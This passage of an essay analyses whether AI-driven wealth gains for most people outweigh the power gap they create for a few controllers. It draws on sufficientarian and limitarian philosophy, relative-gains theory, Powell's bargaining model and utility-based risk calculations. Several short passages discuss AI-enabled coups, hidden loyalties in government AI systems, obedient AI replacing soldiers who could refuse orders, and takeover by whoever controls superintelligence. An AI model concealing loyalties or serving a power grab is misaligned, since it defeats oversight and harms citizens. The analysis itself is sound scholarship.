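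Even when one side can win only if the other loses, the gain and the loss can differ in size, so Drissen prefers to call such contests "win-lose" rather than "zero-sum". Her example is a party leadership race between a candidate who has wanted the job all her life and one who hardly cares. Many of the 990 may be like the second candidate. Someone who has never wanted a say in foreign policy might gladly give it up for two and a half times her income, though she might regret the trade if the people who now decide foreign policy wanted to send her son to war.

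## The case for a minimum share of power or a cap on the largest

A person can accept that power is relative without wanting everyone to have the same amount. She might ask only that everyone has enough, or only that nobody has too much. Philosophers first developed both positions for money, and both are harder to state for power.

### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. He imagined ten people who each need five units of something to stay alive, when only 40 units are available. If the units are split equally, each person gets four and all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people can save those eight. He held that a person has enough money when they are content with what they have, or would be if they thought about it sensibly.

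Roger Crisp set a different threshold in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). He thought the worse off should get priority only while an impartial observer would feel compassion for them. For example, he saw no reason to give fine wine to the rich in Beverly Hills before the super-rich.

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal separated two claims that sufficiency views combine, the positive claim that it is especially important for everyone to have enough and the negative claim that inequality above that level doesn't matter. Most people accept some version of the first, so the dispute is about the second. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes her objection that Frankfurt's argument does not establish that, once everyone has enough, "it does not matter how unequally additional resources are distributed". Crisp's wine example makes the negative claim seem easy to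 accept because both groups are rich, but Casal pointed out that the claim also requires indifference to the gap between the super-rich and people who have only just enough.

If 0.15 units a year is enough in the worked example, none of the 990 had enough before AI and all of them do now. If another 1,000 units became available, someone who accepts the negative claim would have no reason of justice to give them to the 990 rather than to the ten controllers.

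### When enough means nearly equal

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, defend both claims but change what people need enough of. They say a person has enough when she is free from significant pressure against succeeding in each central area of life, such as health, education, social relations and political freedom. Each area has its own threshold, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. If the 990 have too little say in politics, higher incomes do not compensate for it. Unlike Frankfurt, Axelsen and Nielsen don't think being content settles whether someone has enough. The voters in Hadshar's scenario, who accept larger handouts while a few oligarchs decide everything important, may be content and still not have enough political freedom.

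The thresholds also work differently from one area to another. A person in a decent flat has enough housing even if her neighbour has a mansion, but to have enough political influence she needs about as much as others have. Suppose a society gives its aristocrats a second vote and leaves everyone else with one. Axelsen and Nielsen argue that those with one vote are now worse off in absolute terms, because their vote counts for less and the law now ranks them as lesser citizens.

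How much influence people lose when others get a second vote depends on how many others get one. If 400 aristocrats and 600 plebs have one vote each, the plebs can win any vote on which the two groups disagree. If every aristocrat gets a second vote, the plebs lose all of those votes, 800 to 600. But if only the ten controllers in the worked example got a second vote, they would still lose to the other 990 people, 990 to 20. The second votes would still be an insult to the 990, but it is less obvious that they would leave the 990 with too little influence.

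*Having Enough of a Say* responds to this kind of doubt by imagining an electorate of five million in which one random person has two votes. If the extra vote is too trivial to matter, it should not trouble people who want an equal say, and if it does matter, the others no longer have enough say. So anyone who can defend "one person, one vote" by appeal to equality can also defend it by appeal to sufficiency. The paper also gives a reason to prefer sufficiency: if nobody had a vote, everyone would have an equal say, but nobody would have enough.

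This is a good reason to want a minimum as well as equality. But the minimum still depends on how much power others hold, because nobody can tell whether one vote is enough without knowing how many everyone else has.

### A limit on the largest share

In *Having Too Much* (2017), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues for an upper limit on resources. Her view, limitarianism, holds that it is morally impermissible to have more resources than a person needs to flourish fully. She calls anything above that line surplus money. She argues that riches are bad because of their effects in the world as it is, rather than in themselves. One of her two reasons is that urgent needs go unmet, and the other is political.

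Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, she describes several ways money becomes political power. Rich donors can expect favours from the politicians they fund, and their donations help determine who can afford to run. They can also buy newspapers, hire lobbyists and fund think tanks. If they own much of a country's production, they can threaten to move it abroad if voters choose a policy they dislike. They can spend surplus money on all of this without flourishing any less, since surplus money is by definition more than a flourishing life requires.

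Instead of capping fortunes, a government could restrict how they are used to gain power, for example with strict rules on campaign funding. Robeyns supports such rules but doubts that they can restore equality. Rich people would still know other rich people from school and clubs, and would still have private access to officials. Even if they gave up the right to vote, they could fund research that suits them.

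Volacu and Dumitru (2018) challenge the argument in *Assessing Non-intrinsic Limitarianism*, and Timmer (2018) sets out their two objections in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*. The first is that a 100% tax above the line would discourage productive people and so raise less money for those in need. The second is that a cap would not deliver political equality. Even if everyone in a country had exactly €100,000, one person might spend hers on an expensive holiday while another pooled his with like-minded friends to buy influence.

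Timmer answers that a cap is one of several tools, and that some do less harm to incentives. One would tax inheritances by their age, so that people could pass on what they had earned themselves but little of what they had inherited. That may work for old fortunes, but it would do little about AI fortunes for a generation, because the people who hold them mostly made them themselves.

The second objection seems right but incomplete, since the pooling it describes is open to anyone in that country. In the worked example, ten people can outspend the other 990 without organising anyone.

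A more awkward problem is where to set the cap. If it were set at what a person needs to flourish fully, and that were 50 units, the ten controllers could keep 500 between them and still have a 71% chance of winning the lawsuit over the river. *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* therefore sets the limit at the point where the wealthy come to dominate public decisions, regardless of how much they need for a good life. If "dominate" means having a better than even chance in the lawsuit, the limit is 20 units per controller when everyone else has 200 in total, and would have been 8 when everyone else had 80. A cap meant to limit power thus depends on what others hold, just as the floor does.

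In *The Limits of Limitarianism*, Huseby (2023) argues that other principles serve Robeyns's aims better. If the aim is political equality, a cap on wealth seems to be only a means to it. But it may be a practical means, since a tax office can measure wealth more easily than influence.

### Thresholds that hold however far others get ahead

In the lawsuit, no fixed amount is enough. If the controllers' income rose tenfold again, to 18,000 units, and they spent a tenth of it on lawyers, everyone else's chance of winning would fall from 10% to about 1%. To match that 1,800 units of spending, the 990 would need nine times all the 200 units they have. But some kinds of power do not shrink in this way.

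A constitutional veto is the clearest case of a guaranteed minimum share of power. In the assembly with blocs of 160, 60 and 60 votes, the largest bloc had all the power because laws passed by simple majority. If a law needs the consent of every bloc, each has a third of the power on the Banzhaf index. That stays true even if the largest bloc grows to 16,000 votes, so the small blocs don't need to know its size to keep their share.

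However, a veto can only block changes. The 990 could use one to stop a law that reduced their 200 units, but not to make the controllers share later growth or to stop anything the controllers can do without a new law. Rich people can also gain control of a veto meant for the poor. In Rome, the tribunes of the plebs could block public acts on behalf of ordinary citizens. When one tribune, Tiberius Gracchus, proposed in 133 BC to redistribute public land held by the wealthy, another tribune vetoed it. Gracchus overcame the veto only by having the assembly remove his colleague from office.

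Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation. By common estimates, France had about 290 warheads in 2025 and Russia had more than 4,000 in its military stockpile. The French theory is that a force able to destroy several large cities is enough to deter an attack on France, however many more warheads the attacker has. If Russia built another 4,000, France would not obviously be less safe.

This too has a limit. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and each independently has a one in ten chance of surviving a surprise attack. The chance that at least one survives is 88%. If the attacker then buys better satellites, and each missile's chance of surviving falls to one in a hundred, the chance that at least one survives drops to 18%. The country would need about 210 missiles to get back to 88%. Twenty missiles, which were enough when the attacker only added warheads, are no longer enough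 once it has better satellites. A working missile shield would have the same effect.

In both cases, a fixed amount of power can be enough only while the weaker party can still block or punish the stronger one, however much power the stronger one gains. Once the stronger party finds a way to bypass the veto or destroy the missiles, the weaker party must again keep up with its gains.

Ordinary people have long held something like a veto over their rulers, because rulers needed soldiers, who could refuse to shoot, and officials, who could stall. Obedient AI systems could do both jobs, which would let rulers bypass this veto without changing any law.

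### Floors and ceilings for power over AI

Some proposals to spread power over AI would set a minimum share, while others would cap the largest. The condition about blocking and punishing is a useful test for both kinds.

Wide access to strong models raises the floor. It probably reduces output only a little and may increase it, although developers who give models away have less revenue to invest in the next ones. The risk to safety could be large, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Access also increases people's relative power less than it seems to. If each of the 990 runs one copy of a model and the controllers run 9,000 copies of the same model, the controllers' copies still do about 90% of the work. Running AI on that scale takes specialised chips and large data centres, which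 people do not get from published weights.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed a narrower kind of access, in which developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has them to itself. A legislature or a court could then use AI as good as the government's to look for hidden loyalties in the government's systems. This is closer to a veto than to giving everyone access, and carries less risk of misuse. But it works only if inspectors can still find hidden loyalties as methods of concealing them improve, and nobody knows whether they can.

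Limits on computing power reduce the most power that anyone can gain from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre called for hard caps on the computation used to train or run a single AI system, mainly to keep people from losing control of very powerful systems. These caps would not fully limit a company's power, because it could run many systems that each stay under the cap. A limit on each company's total computing would prevent this.

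Such a limit might eliminate much of the gain from AI. Suppose it wiped out half of the 1,900 extra units in the worked example and the whole loss fell on the controllers, leaving them with 850. Everyone else's chance of winning the lawsuit would rise only from 10% to 19%. Less would be lost if the limit moved computing to other people instead of removing it. Either way, an enforcement body would have to inspect the data centres and punish violators, and it would need a good deal of power itself.

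Spreading data centres across countries can raise the minimum share of power, cap the largest, or do neither, depending on who can switch them off. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to help pay for very large AI computing centres in Europe. If European governments control them, Europe's minimum share rises. If a foreign company instead splits its computing equally among rented sites in five countries, each country can threaten to shut down a fifth of it. That threat can limit the company's power, but it weakens whenever the company builds elsewhere. Splitting work across sites also tends to raise costs and gives thieves and saboteurs more targets.

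Dispersal can even weaken another check, deterrence between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states may deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the data centres behind it. This follows the logic of nuclear deterrence, and it requires targets that rivals can find and reach. It protects states strong enough to carry out sabotage, and the 990 would benefit only if one of those states acted for them.

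A public stake in AI firms can raise the minimum share of power and reduce the largest at the same time. If the 990 owned a claim to 30% of the controllers' income, they would have 740 units against 1,260, and their chance of winning the lawsuit would be 37%. Total output need not fall, though it could if investors build less because they keep less of the income. But a stake without votes, such as Amazon's or Google's in Anthropic, gives its owner no say over what the machines do. The US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

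By contrast, when the Japanese firm Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel that year, the US government took a single "golden share", which carries almost no money but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI company would be a floor in the strict sense, because its veto power would not shrink as the company grew. It might slow the company down, and it could improve safety if its holder used it to stop a dangerous release. But the president would hold it, not the 990, so its value to them would depend on whether they could still remove a president who used it badly.

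## The case that a power gap makes shared wealth insecure

A golden share protects people only while the company obeys it, and income can be just as insecure. Each of the 990 is richer after AI, but her 0.2 units do her no good if the controllers take them back. So even someone who cares only about absolute gains has a reason to care about the gap in power.

Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar problem between states. Two states can sign a deal that makes both richer, but there is no world government to protect the weaker one afterwards, a condition these scholars call anarchy.

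### Why states refuse deals that would enrich them

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that an insecure state has to ask who would gain more from a deal, as well as whether the deal would make it richer, because a partner that gets twice as much could use the difference to damage or destroy it. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that wealth can pay for schools or for military technology, so a state offered a very lopsided deal may prefer not to trade at all.

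Open University course material uses relations between China and the United States to illustrate the point. A clear case came in October 2022, when the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. American firms lost customers, which the government accepted to slow a military rival.

Scholars known as liberal institutionalists thought states could cooperate more easily than this. They often relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In a version from the teaching post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Over three rounds, two sides that always cheat lose 15 each, while two that always cooperate lose 3 each. The institutionalists reasoned that states that expect to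 keep meeting can punish cheating, so cooperation can last.

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988), Joseph Grieco argued that liberal institutionalists had misunderstood the problem, because states fear their partners' gains as well as their cheating. He wrote a state's payoff as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it cares about the gap. He expected *k* to be larger between enemies than between allies.

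In the worked example, the controllers gain 1,780 and the other 990 people gain 120. On Grieco's formula, the 990 would refuse the change if they could whenever *k* was above about 0.07, so even a mild concern about the gap would outweigh having two and a half times their old income.

Duncan Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less when there are many. Suppose a deal gives one state 2 units and its partner 3. If there are no other states, the first state falls behind by 1. If there are eight others, it still falls 1 behind its partner but moves 2 ahead of each of the rest. And if it refuses, its partner may make the deal with one of them instead. In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided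 the realist argument.

### Why a state that only wants to be rich watches its rival

Grieco's formula assumes that states care about relative gains. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell explained how that concern could arise among states that care only about their own absolute gains. In his model, if an attacker would lose more than it gained by fighting, a state can safely accept any deal that enriches it. But if an attacker would lose little, a partner that gained more from the deal might attack, so the state has to watch the gap to protect its own wealth.

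The first and fourth positions on AI therefore conflict much less than they appear to. People who hold them can agree that only absolute gains matter but disagree about whether those who control AI could profit by taking those gains away.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, worked out when an attack would be profitable. He treated war as what happens when bargaining fails, an approach that an essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute for the study of global conflict, calls the modern paradigm. In its simplest form, his model works as follows:

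1. Two states divide a territory. The first holds a share *q* and the second holds the rest.
2. They take turns proposing a new division. A state that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it and make another, or attack.
3. An attack ends with one state holding everything. The first state wins with probability *p*, which both states know, and fighting costs it *c* whether it wins or loses.
4. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c* to the first state, while the present division is worth *q*. If *p* − *c* is larger than *q*, it would rather fight than leave things as they are.

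Suppose a state holds half the territory, has an 80% chance of winning all of it in a war, and would suffer losses worth 10% of the territory by fighting. War is then worth 70% of the territory to it, which is more than it holds. If the other state knows this, it hands over another 20% of the territory and avoids a war. At most one side can want to fight, because the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%, and so do their shares.

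War becomes possible when the threatened state doesn't know its rival's cost of fighting. A larger concession makes an attack less likely but leaves the state with less, so it often offers too little to rule one out. Powell calculated the risk assuming each state thinks the other's cost could be anything from nothing to the value of the whole territory, with every value equally likely. The probability of war is then the difference between *p* and *q* minus the square of that difference. In the example, it is 0.3 − 0.09, or 21%. The probability levels off at 25% once the difference reaches one half, though Powell noted that the exact ceiling depends on the costs he assumed.

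The danger of war in this model comes from a mismatch between what a state has and what it could win. If a state has 90% of the power and 90% of the territory, neither side wants to fight. This contradicts both the view that an even balance of power is always safest and the view that one dominant state keeps the peace. The historical studies Powell reviewed had conflicting results, and he suggested this was partly because they didn't account for how much each state already held.

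But the weaker side can be insecure even when the risk of war is low. As it becomes weaker, it faces greater demands from its rival and may give up a great deal without fighting.

### The worked example as a conflict

Powell took each side's chance of winning as given. For the worked example, a standard formula from economics makes it depend on resources:

chance of winning = (own resources)^*m* ÷ [(own resources)^*m* + (other side's resources)^*m*]

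The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. With *m* = 1, a side with 90% of the resources wins 90% of the time, as in the lawsuit over the river. With *m* = 2, it wins 98.8% of the time, because 1,800 squared is 81 times 200 squared. Fighting destroys a share *d* of all output, and the winner takes what is left.

The controllers have 1,800 units if they don't fight. With *m* = 1, they can expect 90% of whatever survives, which is at most 1,800, so they never gain by seizing. With *m* = 2, they can expect about 1,976 units before destruction, and they gain if *d* is below 8.9%. Everyone else can then expect about 24 units before destruction, less than the 80 they began with.

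| *m* | Controllers' chance of winning | Who could gain by fighting | Only if fighting destroys less than | Everyone else's expected units, before destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75% | Everyone else | 60% of output | 500 |
| 1 | 90% | Nobody | – | 200 |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | Controllers | 6.7% | 71 |
| 2 | 98.8% | Controllers | 8.9% | 24 |
| 3 | 99.9% | Controllers | 9.9% | 3 |

When resources matter little, as in the row for *m* = 0.5, the poorer side could gain from a conflict, since it has a quarter of the power but only a tenth of the income. The controllers become dangerous when *m* rises above 1. Nobody knows what *m* would be in a conflict between the owners of AI and everyone else, and it would presumably differ between a street battle and a cyberattack.

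Before AI, the controllers were at risk. With *m* = 2, everyone else would have won 94% of the time with their 80 units against the controllers' 20, and they could have gained by seizing if *d* was below 15%. So AI moves the insecurity from the ten controllers to the other 990 people, rather than making a previously safe society insecure.

If controllers would lose as much by fighting as before, they would have slightly less reason to seize wealth after AI, because they would already have 90% of output and could take only the other 10%. The fear of a power gap therefore makes most sense if AI also reduces those losses or makes force more decisive. It might do so if machines fought in place of soldiers, or if everyone else lost the means to do much damage.

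### What a threat could take without a fight

The controllers might not have to fight, because everyone else could pay them not to. Suppose *m* = 2 and a fight would destroy 5% of output. The controllers could then expect 1,877 units from a fight. If everyone else knows this, they hand over 77 units to avoid one and keep 123.

Powell assumed that a deal doesn't change the balance of power, but in this example it does. The controllers now have 1,877 units and everyone else has 123, so the controllers could expect 1,892 from a fight and can demand another 15. Each new demand is smaller than the last, and everyone else ends up with about 106 units.

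That is barely half of the 200, though still more than the 80 they had before AI. Whatever *m* is, the controllers can't expect to gain more from a fight than the output that survives it, so everyone else can keep at least the amount that fighting would destroy. If that is 4% of output or more, everyone else has at least 80 units even when the controllers are certain to win. If the controllers could seize everything while destroying almost no output, everyone else would have almost nothing. The 990's protection in this model therefore depends on their ability to make a seizure destructive.

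Sharing more output would not solve the problem if the controllers kept their power. Suppose they agree to give everyone else half of all output, or 1,000 units, but keep the machines, and suppose strength depends on the machines, not on income. Even with *m* = 1, the controllers would win 90% of fights but receive only 50% of output, so they would gain by fighting unless the fight destroyed more than 44% of output. This is Powell's mismatch, and it makes generous payments less secure than modest ones unless people also get some control over the machines.

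The incentive to fight may be strongest before the controllers become dominant. Suppose everyone else can see that output is about to rise to 2,000 units, and that they could run the machines themselves. With *m* = 2 and their old advantage of 80 to 20, they could expect to get 1,882 units by seizing the machines, minus whatever the fight destroyed, compared with 200 if they wait. They would gain unless the fight destroyed at least about 89% of output. The controllers could try to prevent this by promising a larger share, but nobody could make them keep the promise once they were dominant.

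This part of the model is probably too pessimistic. Few people can foresee a technological change that clearly, and a crowd that seized a data centre might not know how to run it. Still, the model suggests that a rapid shift in power can be more dangerous than a large but stable gap.

### When wealth is not force and others can intervene

These figures all hold only if each side can turn its entire wealth into force. The controllers may hold most of their wealth in shares and data centres, which are not weapons. If they could convert only a third of it while everyone else converted everything, the contest would be 600 against 200. With *m* = 2, the controllers would win 90% of the time. That equals their present share of output, so they couldn't expect to gain from fighting even if it destroyed nothing.

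But the 990 would find it harder to convert everything, because ordinary people need most of their income to live on. If they could spare only a tenth of it, they would have 20 units for the conflict. The controllers could then restore their 90% chance of winning with 60 units, one thirtieth of their wealth. With more than that, they could gain if fighting were cheap enough.

Outsiders could help everyone else a lot. With *m* = 2, an ally that contributed 400 units would give everyone else 600 against the controllers' 1,800. The controllers' chance of winning would fall to 90%, and they would no longer gain from a seizure. However, the ally might want payment, and a foreign power could also side with the controllers.

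The most useful allies for the 990 might be some of the controllers. Snidal's point about many actors applies here, because the ten controllers are a single side only if they act together. Each has 180 units, less than the 200 that the 990 have combined. If the ten split into two equal camps with 900 units each, the camp that won over the 990 would have 1,100 units and, with *m* = 2, a 60% chance of beating the other. Both camps would therefore have a reason to treat the 990 well.

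But the ten could agree to divide the spoils, and organising ten people is far easier than organising 990. The example also overstates the strength of the other 990 by treating them as one actor. If only a tenth of them joined a fight, their side would again have 20 units against 1,800.

### From states to citizens

The model leaves out law, which is a reasonable simplification for states but not for people who live under one government. *Asymmetry, Parity, and (Civil) War* examines whether theories about the relative power of states can help explain civil wars, where the two sides once shared a government, as the two sides in the worked example still do.

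A working legal system makes seizure much harder. A controller who sends armed machines to take someone's house has to deal with police, courts and perhaps the army, which can inflict losses on the controller and make the attempt less likely to succeed. Citizens also have ties to each other that states mostly lack. The controllers have relatives, employees and neighbours among the 990, and may not want to rob them even if they would gain from it. Real controllers may also care less about an extra tenth of income than those in the model, particularly if they could lose everything by trying to take it.

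However, a government can also make taking things less destructive. If the controllers gained control of a legislature, they could vote to end the payments to everyone else. This would be legal and would destroy almost nothing. When *d* is close to zero, the controllers gain as soon as *m* is above 1. Politics can also be very decisive, since a party with slightly more than half the seats often controls the whole government. In this respect a citizen may be less secure than a state, because a state's rivals can't end its income by passing a law.

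Voting gives the 990 an advantage that the model does not include, because each of their votes counts as much as a controller's. This protects their income only while they can choose candidates who would defend it. In Hadshar's scenario, where AI companies in effect decide who can run, the 990 could keep winning elections and still be unable to stop a cut in their payments.

The institutionalists' answer to Waltz and Grieco also becomes weaker if one group can dominate a country permanently. Repeated dealings discourage cheating only if the victim can retaliate later. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that the prisoner's dilemma turns into a different game once one player can get rid of the other for good. The same would apply if the dominant group left everyone else alive but unable to strike back in court, at the polls or by force.

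Law is therefore strongest when its enforcers don't depend on the controllers. If obedient AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials who can now refuse orders, the safety of the 200 units would depend on whose orders the systems obeyed.

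## How much risk a richer life can make up for

If nobody can guarantee the 200 units, AI is a gamble for everyone else. Their income would probably be much higher, but it could be much lower. Whether they should accept the gamble depends on how likely a loss is, which the bargaining model could not determine, and on how much good the extra income would do compared with the harm of a loss. Economists have a standard way to estimate the second.

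### How fast extra income loses its value

An extra $1,000 usually matters less to a person who already has a lot. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Utility is how well off someone is, and marginal utility is what one more unit of income adds to it. The number η (eta) describes how fast marginal utility falls as income rises. If one woman has twice another's income, an extra dollar does the richer one (1/2)^η as much good, which is half as much when η = 1 and a quarter as much when η = 2.

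The utility of an income *c* is then:

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η), or ln *c* if η = 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount every time income doubles. Daniel Bernoulli assumed this logarithmic form when he introduced the mathematical idea of utility in 1738.

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η from six large surveys that asked people in more than 50 countries how happy or satisfied they were between 1972 and 2005. For each survey, they found the η that best matched how happiness rose with household income, after adjusting for age, education, marriage and work. The six estimates fell between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. People might bunch their answers near the top of the scale, which would make η look too high, but correcting for this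 lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24.

The estimates agree closely, but they describe people with fairly ordinary incomes. Layard and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of incomes, where they saw no clear pattern and suspected errors in the data. Someone whose income falls by nine-tenths or rises 25 times may end up well outside the range they studied. They also compared people within the same country, so their figure may partly reflect the pleasure of having more than others there.

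The British government uses η to help set its discount rate, the yearly rate at which officials mark down benefits that arrive later. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets η at 1, though it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 in their independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (June 2026). They weighed British evidence that pointed to about 1.5 against surveys in which the median respondent chose 1. The Treasury later announced a cut in the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (WDEZ), but that rate depends on several assumptions besides η.

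Freeman and Groom gave little weight to studies of private risk-taking, because a government comparing other people's incomes is in a different position from a household buying insurance. The 990 are more like the household, since they would bear the loss themselves, and British insurance data imply an η of about 2.19. But Layard and colleagues report that estimates from risky choices range from about 0, for some game-show contestants, to more than 10. It therefore seems sensible to try values from 1 to 2.

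### Where the gamble breaks even

Suppose AI gives each of the 990 two and a half times her old income, but with a chance *q* that she instead falls to a tenth of it for good. If η = 1, her break-even point works out as follows:

1. Call her starting income 1, so her starting utility is ln 1 = 0.
2. If things go well, her utility rises to ln 2.5, or about 0.92.
3. If they go badly, it falls to ln 0.1, or about −2.30.
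4. She breaks even when (1 − *q*) × 0.92 = *q* × 2.30, which gives *q* = 0.92 ÷ 3.22, or about 28%.

If η = 2, utility is 1 − 1/*c*. The gain then raises her utility by 0.6 and the loss lowers it by 9, so she breaks even when the chance of the loss is 0.6 ÷ 9.6, or 6.25%.

| η | Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | Break-even risk if income rises 2.5 times | Break-even risk if it rises 25 times | Highest break-even risk at any income |
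| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 cents | 28% | 58% | No ceiling below 100% |
| 1.25 | 42 cents | 21% | 42% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 35 cents | 15% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 25 cents | 6.25% | 9.6% | 10% |

The ceiling exists because, when η is above 1, each doubling of income adds less utility than the one before. With η = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so the total never exceeds 1 however many doublings she gets. Falling to a tenth of her income lowers her utility by 9, so no increase in income can justify a chance of that fall above 1 in 10. With η = 1, every doubling adds the same 0.69, and enough of them can outweigh almost any risk.

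The choice of η matters more than whether AI makes people 2.5 or 25 times as rich. A person with η = 1.25 should accept a 15% risk to become 2.5 times as rich, but a person with η = 2 should refuse that risk even to become 25 times as rich.

The break-even risk also depends on how far her income could fall. If a safeguard kept it from ever falling below half its old level, the break-even risk for a 2.5-fold gain would rise to 57% with η = 1 and 37.5% with η = 2. In the example where everyone else paid the controllers not to fight, the people who paid kept 106 units, more than the 80 they began with, so even the bad outcome left them richer.

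The economist Charles Jones studied a harsher version of the gamble, in which the possible loss is human extinction. In the simplest model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration. With η = 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η = 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

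If the yearly risk is 2%, people should not use AI at all, whichever value is right. Jones assumed a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so a 2% chance of losing it is as bad as losing about 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% that AI adds.

### Someone living on three dollars a day

The break-even figures depend only on how many times larger or smaller an income becomes, so the formula gives the same answer for a woman living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, as for one living on $300. That is hard to believe, because going from $3 to $7.50 can mean enough food and a doctor for a sick child. In sub-Saharan Africa roughly 1 child in 15 dies before the age of five, against about 1 in 200 in rich countries, and poverty is a large part of the reason.

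Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. HM Treasury tells officials to discount health benefits at a lower rate for this reason. In a second model, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for growth of 10% a year. With η = 2, the answer was 4.9%, or 29% if AI also halved the yearly death rate.

The same reasoning applies to the woman on $3 a day, though her possible loss is also worse than the formula suggests. Living on a tenth of her income, 30 cents a day, would probably kill her. Suppose she can expect to live 35 more years at her current income, or 45 more on $7.50 a day. If she counts only years of life, she breaks even at a 22% chance of dying at once (10 ÷ 45), whatever η is. A comfortable woman whose remaining life AI would extend from 45 years to 46 should accept only about 2%. These life expectancies are invented, but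 poor people do generally have more years to gain.

Jones also expected poor people to be more willing to risk their lives for a higher income, but his formula can't show how much more. With η = 2 and his value for a year of life in the United States, the value of being alive falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $16 a day, yet billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living.

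A very poor person can reasonably accept a risk that a rich one would refuse. This doesn't entitle the people who control AI to impose the risk on her. But comfortable people who would stop AI because the risk isn't worth it to them would also be deciding for her, and she might lose more from their caution than they would.

### The risks people already run

The calculation so far assumes that people's present incomes are safe, but war, disease and bad government put them at risk. Suppose each of the 990 would have a 5% chance of falling to a tenth of her income even without AI. With η = 2, she should then accept a total risk of about 11% with AI, because she would face 5 percentage points of that risk anyway.

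Suppose the power gap by itself gives her an 8% chance of ruin. If her present income were safe, she should refuse, because 8% is above 6.25%. If she already runs the 5% risk and AI leaves it unchanged, her total risk is nearly 13%, so she should still refuse. But if better medicine and greater wealth cut the old risk to 1%, her total is about 9%, and she should accept. A fair comparison therefore has to count the risks AI removes as well as those it adds.

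The comparison should also count other ways of getting the wealth. Jones noted that it may be best to delay AI until people have made it safer. If η = 2 and there is no risk without AI, a 3% chance of ruin makes the 200 units worth no more to everyone else than a safe 116, so they could give up 84 units for safeguards that removed the risk and be no worse off. With η = 1, they should give up only about 18. But refusing AI may not remove the danger if another country builds it anyway, and people might then face the power gap without the extra income.

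### Power itself and losses nobody can reverse

These figures count power only as protection for income. But the 990 lose much of their say even if nobody takes their money, and some of them would pay to get that say back. Suppose each would give up a fifth of her income to do so. Then 2.5 times her original income counts as only 2 times, and a tenth of her original income counts as 0.08. The break-even risk falls from 28% to about 22% with η = 1, and from 6.25% to about 4% with η = 2. If she would give up three-fifths, the gain disappears and no added risk is worth taking. Studies of η don't measure what people would pay for a say, so this fraction is largely guesswork.

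Some losses also can't be undone. Suppose she has 40 years to live, and a fall would last only ten of them before she recovered to two and a half times her old income. With η = 2, she could then accept a 25% chance of falling instead of 6.25%. But a seizure of power might be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts great medical and material benefits from advanced AI, but also warns of a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence and of concentrations of power that are hard to reverse.

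A society that rejects AI can usually adopt it later, but it may never recover from losing everything. This favours waiting, especially for people who care about the distant future. In a version of Jones's model where AI brings unlimited consumption at once, giving more weight to the future lowered the acceptable risk of extinction from about 7% to 3% with η = 2, partly because ordinary growth would have made people much richer anyway. But when AI also halved death rates, giving more weight to the future raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of future generations then counted for much more.

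It also matters whether people are ruined separately or together. If each of the 990 faces an independent 6.25% risk of ruin, about 62 of them will probably be ruined, and the other 928 can support them. If there is instead a 6.25% chance that all 990 are ruined at once, each person's risk is the same, but only the controllers would be left to help.

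## Whether low rank harms people, and whether minding it is reasonable

Low rank might harm the 990 even if their income were safe and nobody used power against them. Thompson dismissed this kind of worry as jealousy. He would be wrong if low rank harms people, or if they have good reason to object to it whether or not it harms them.

### Growth, windfalls and happiness

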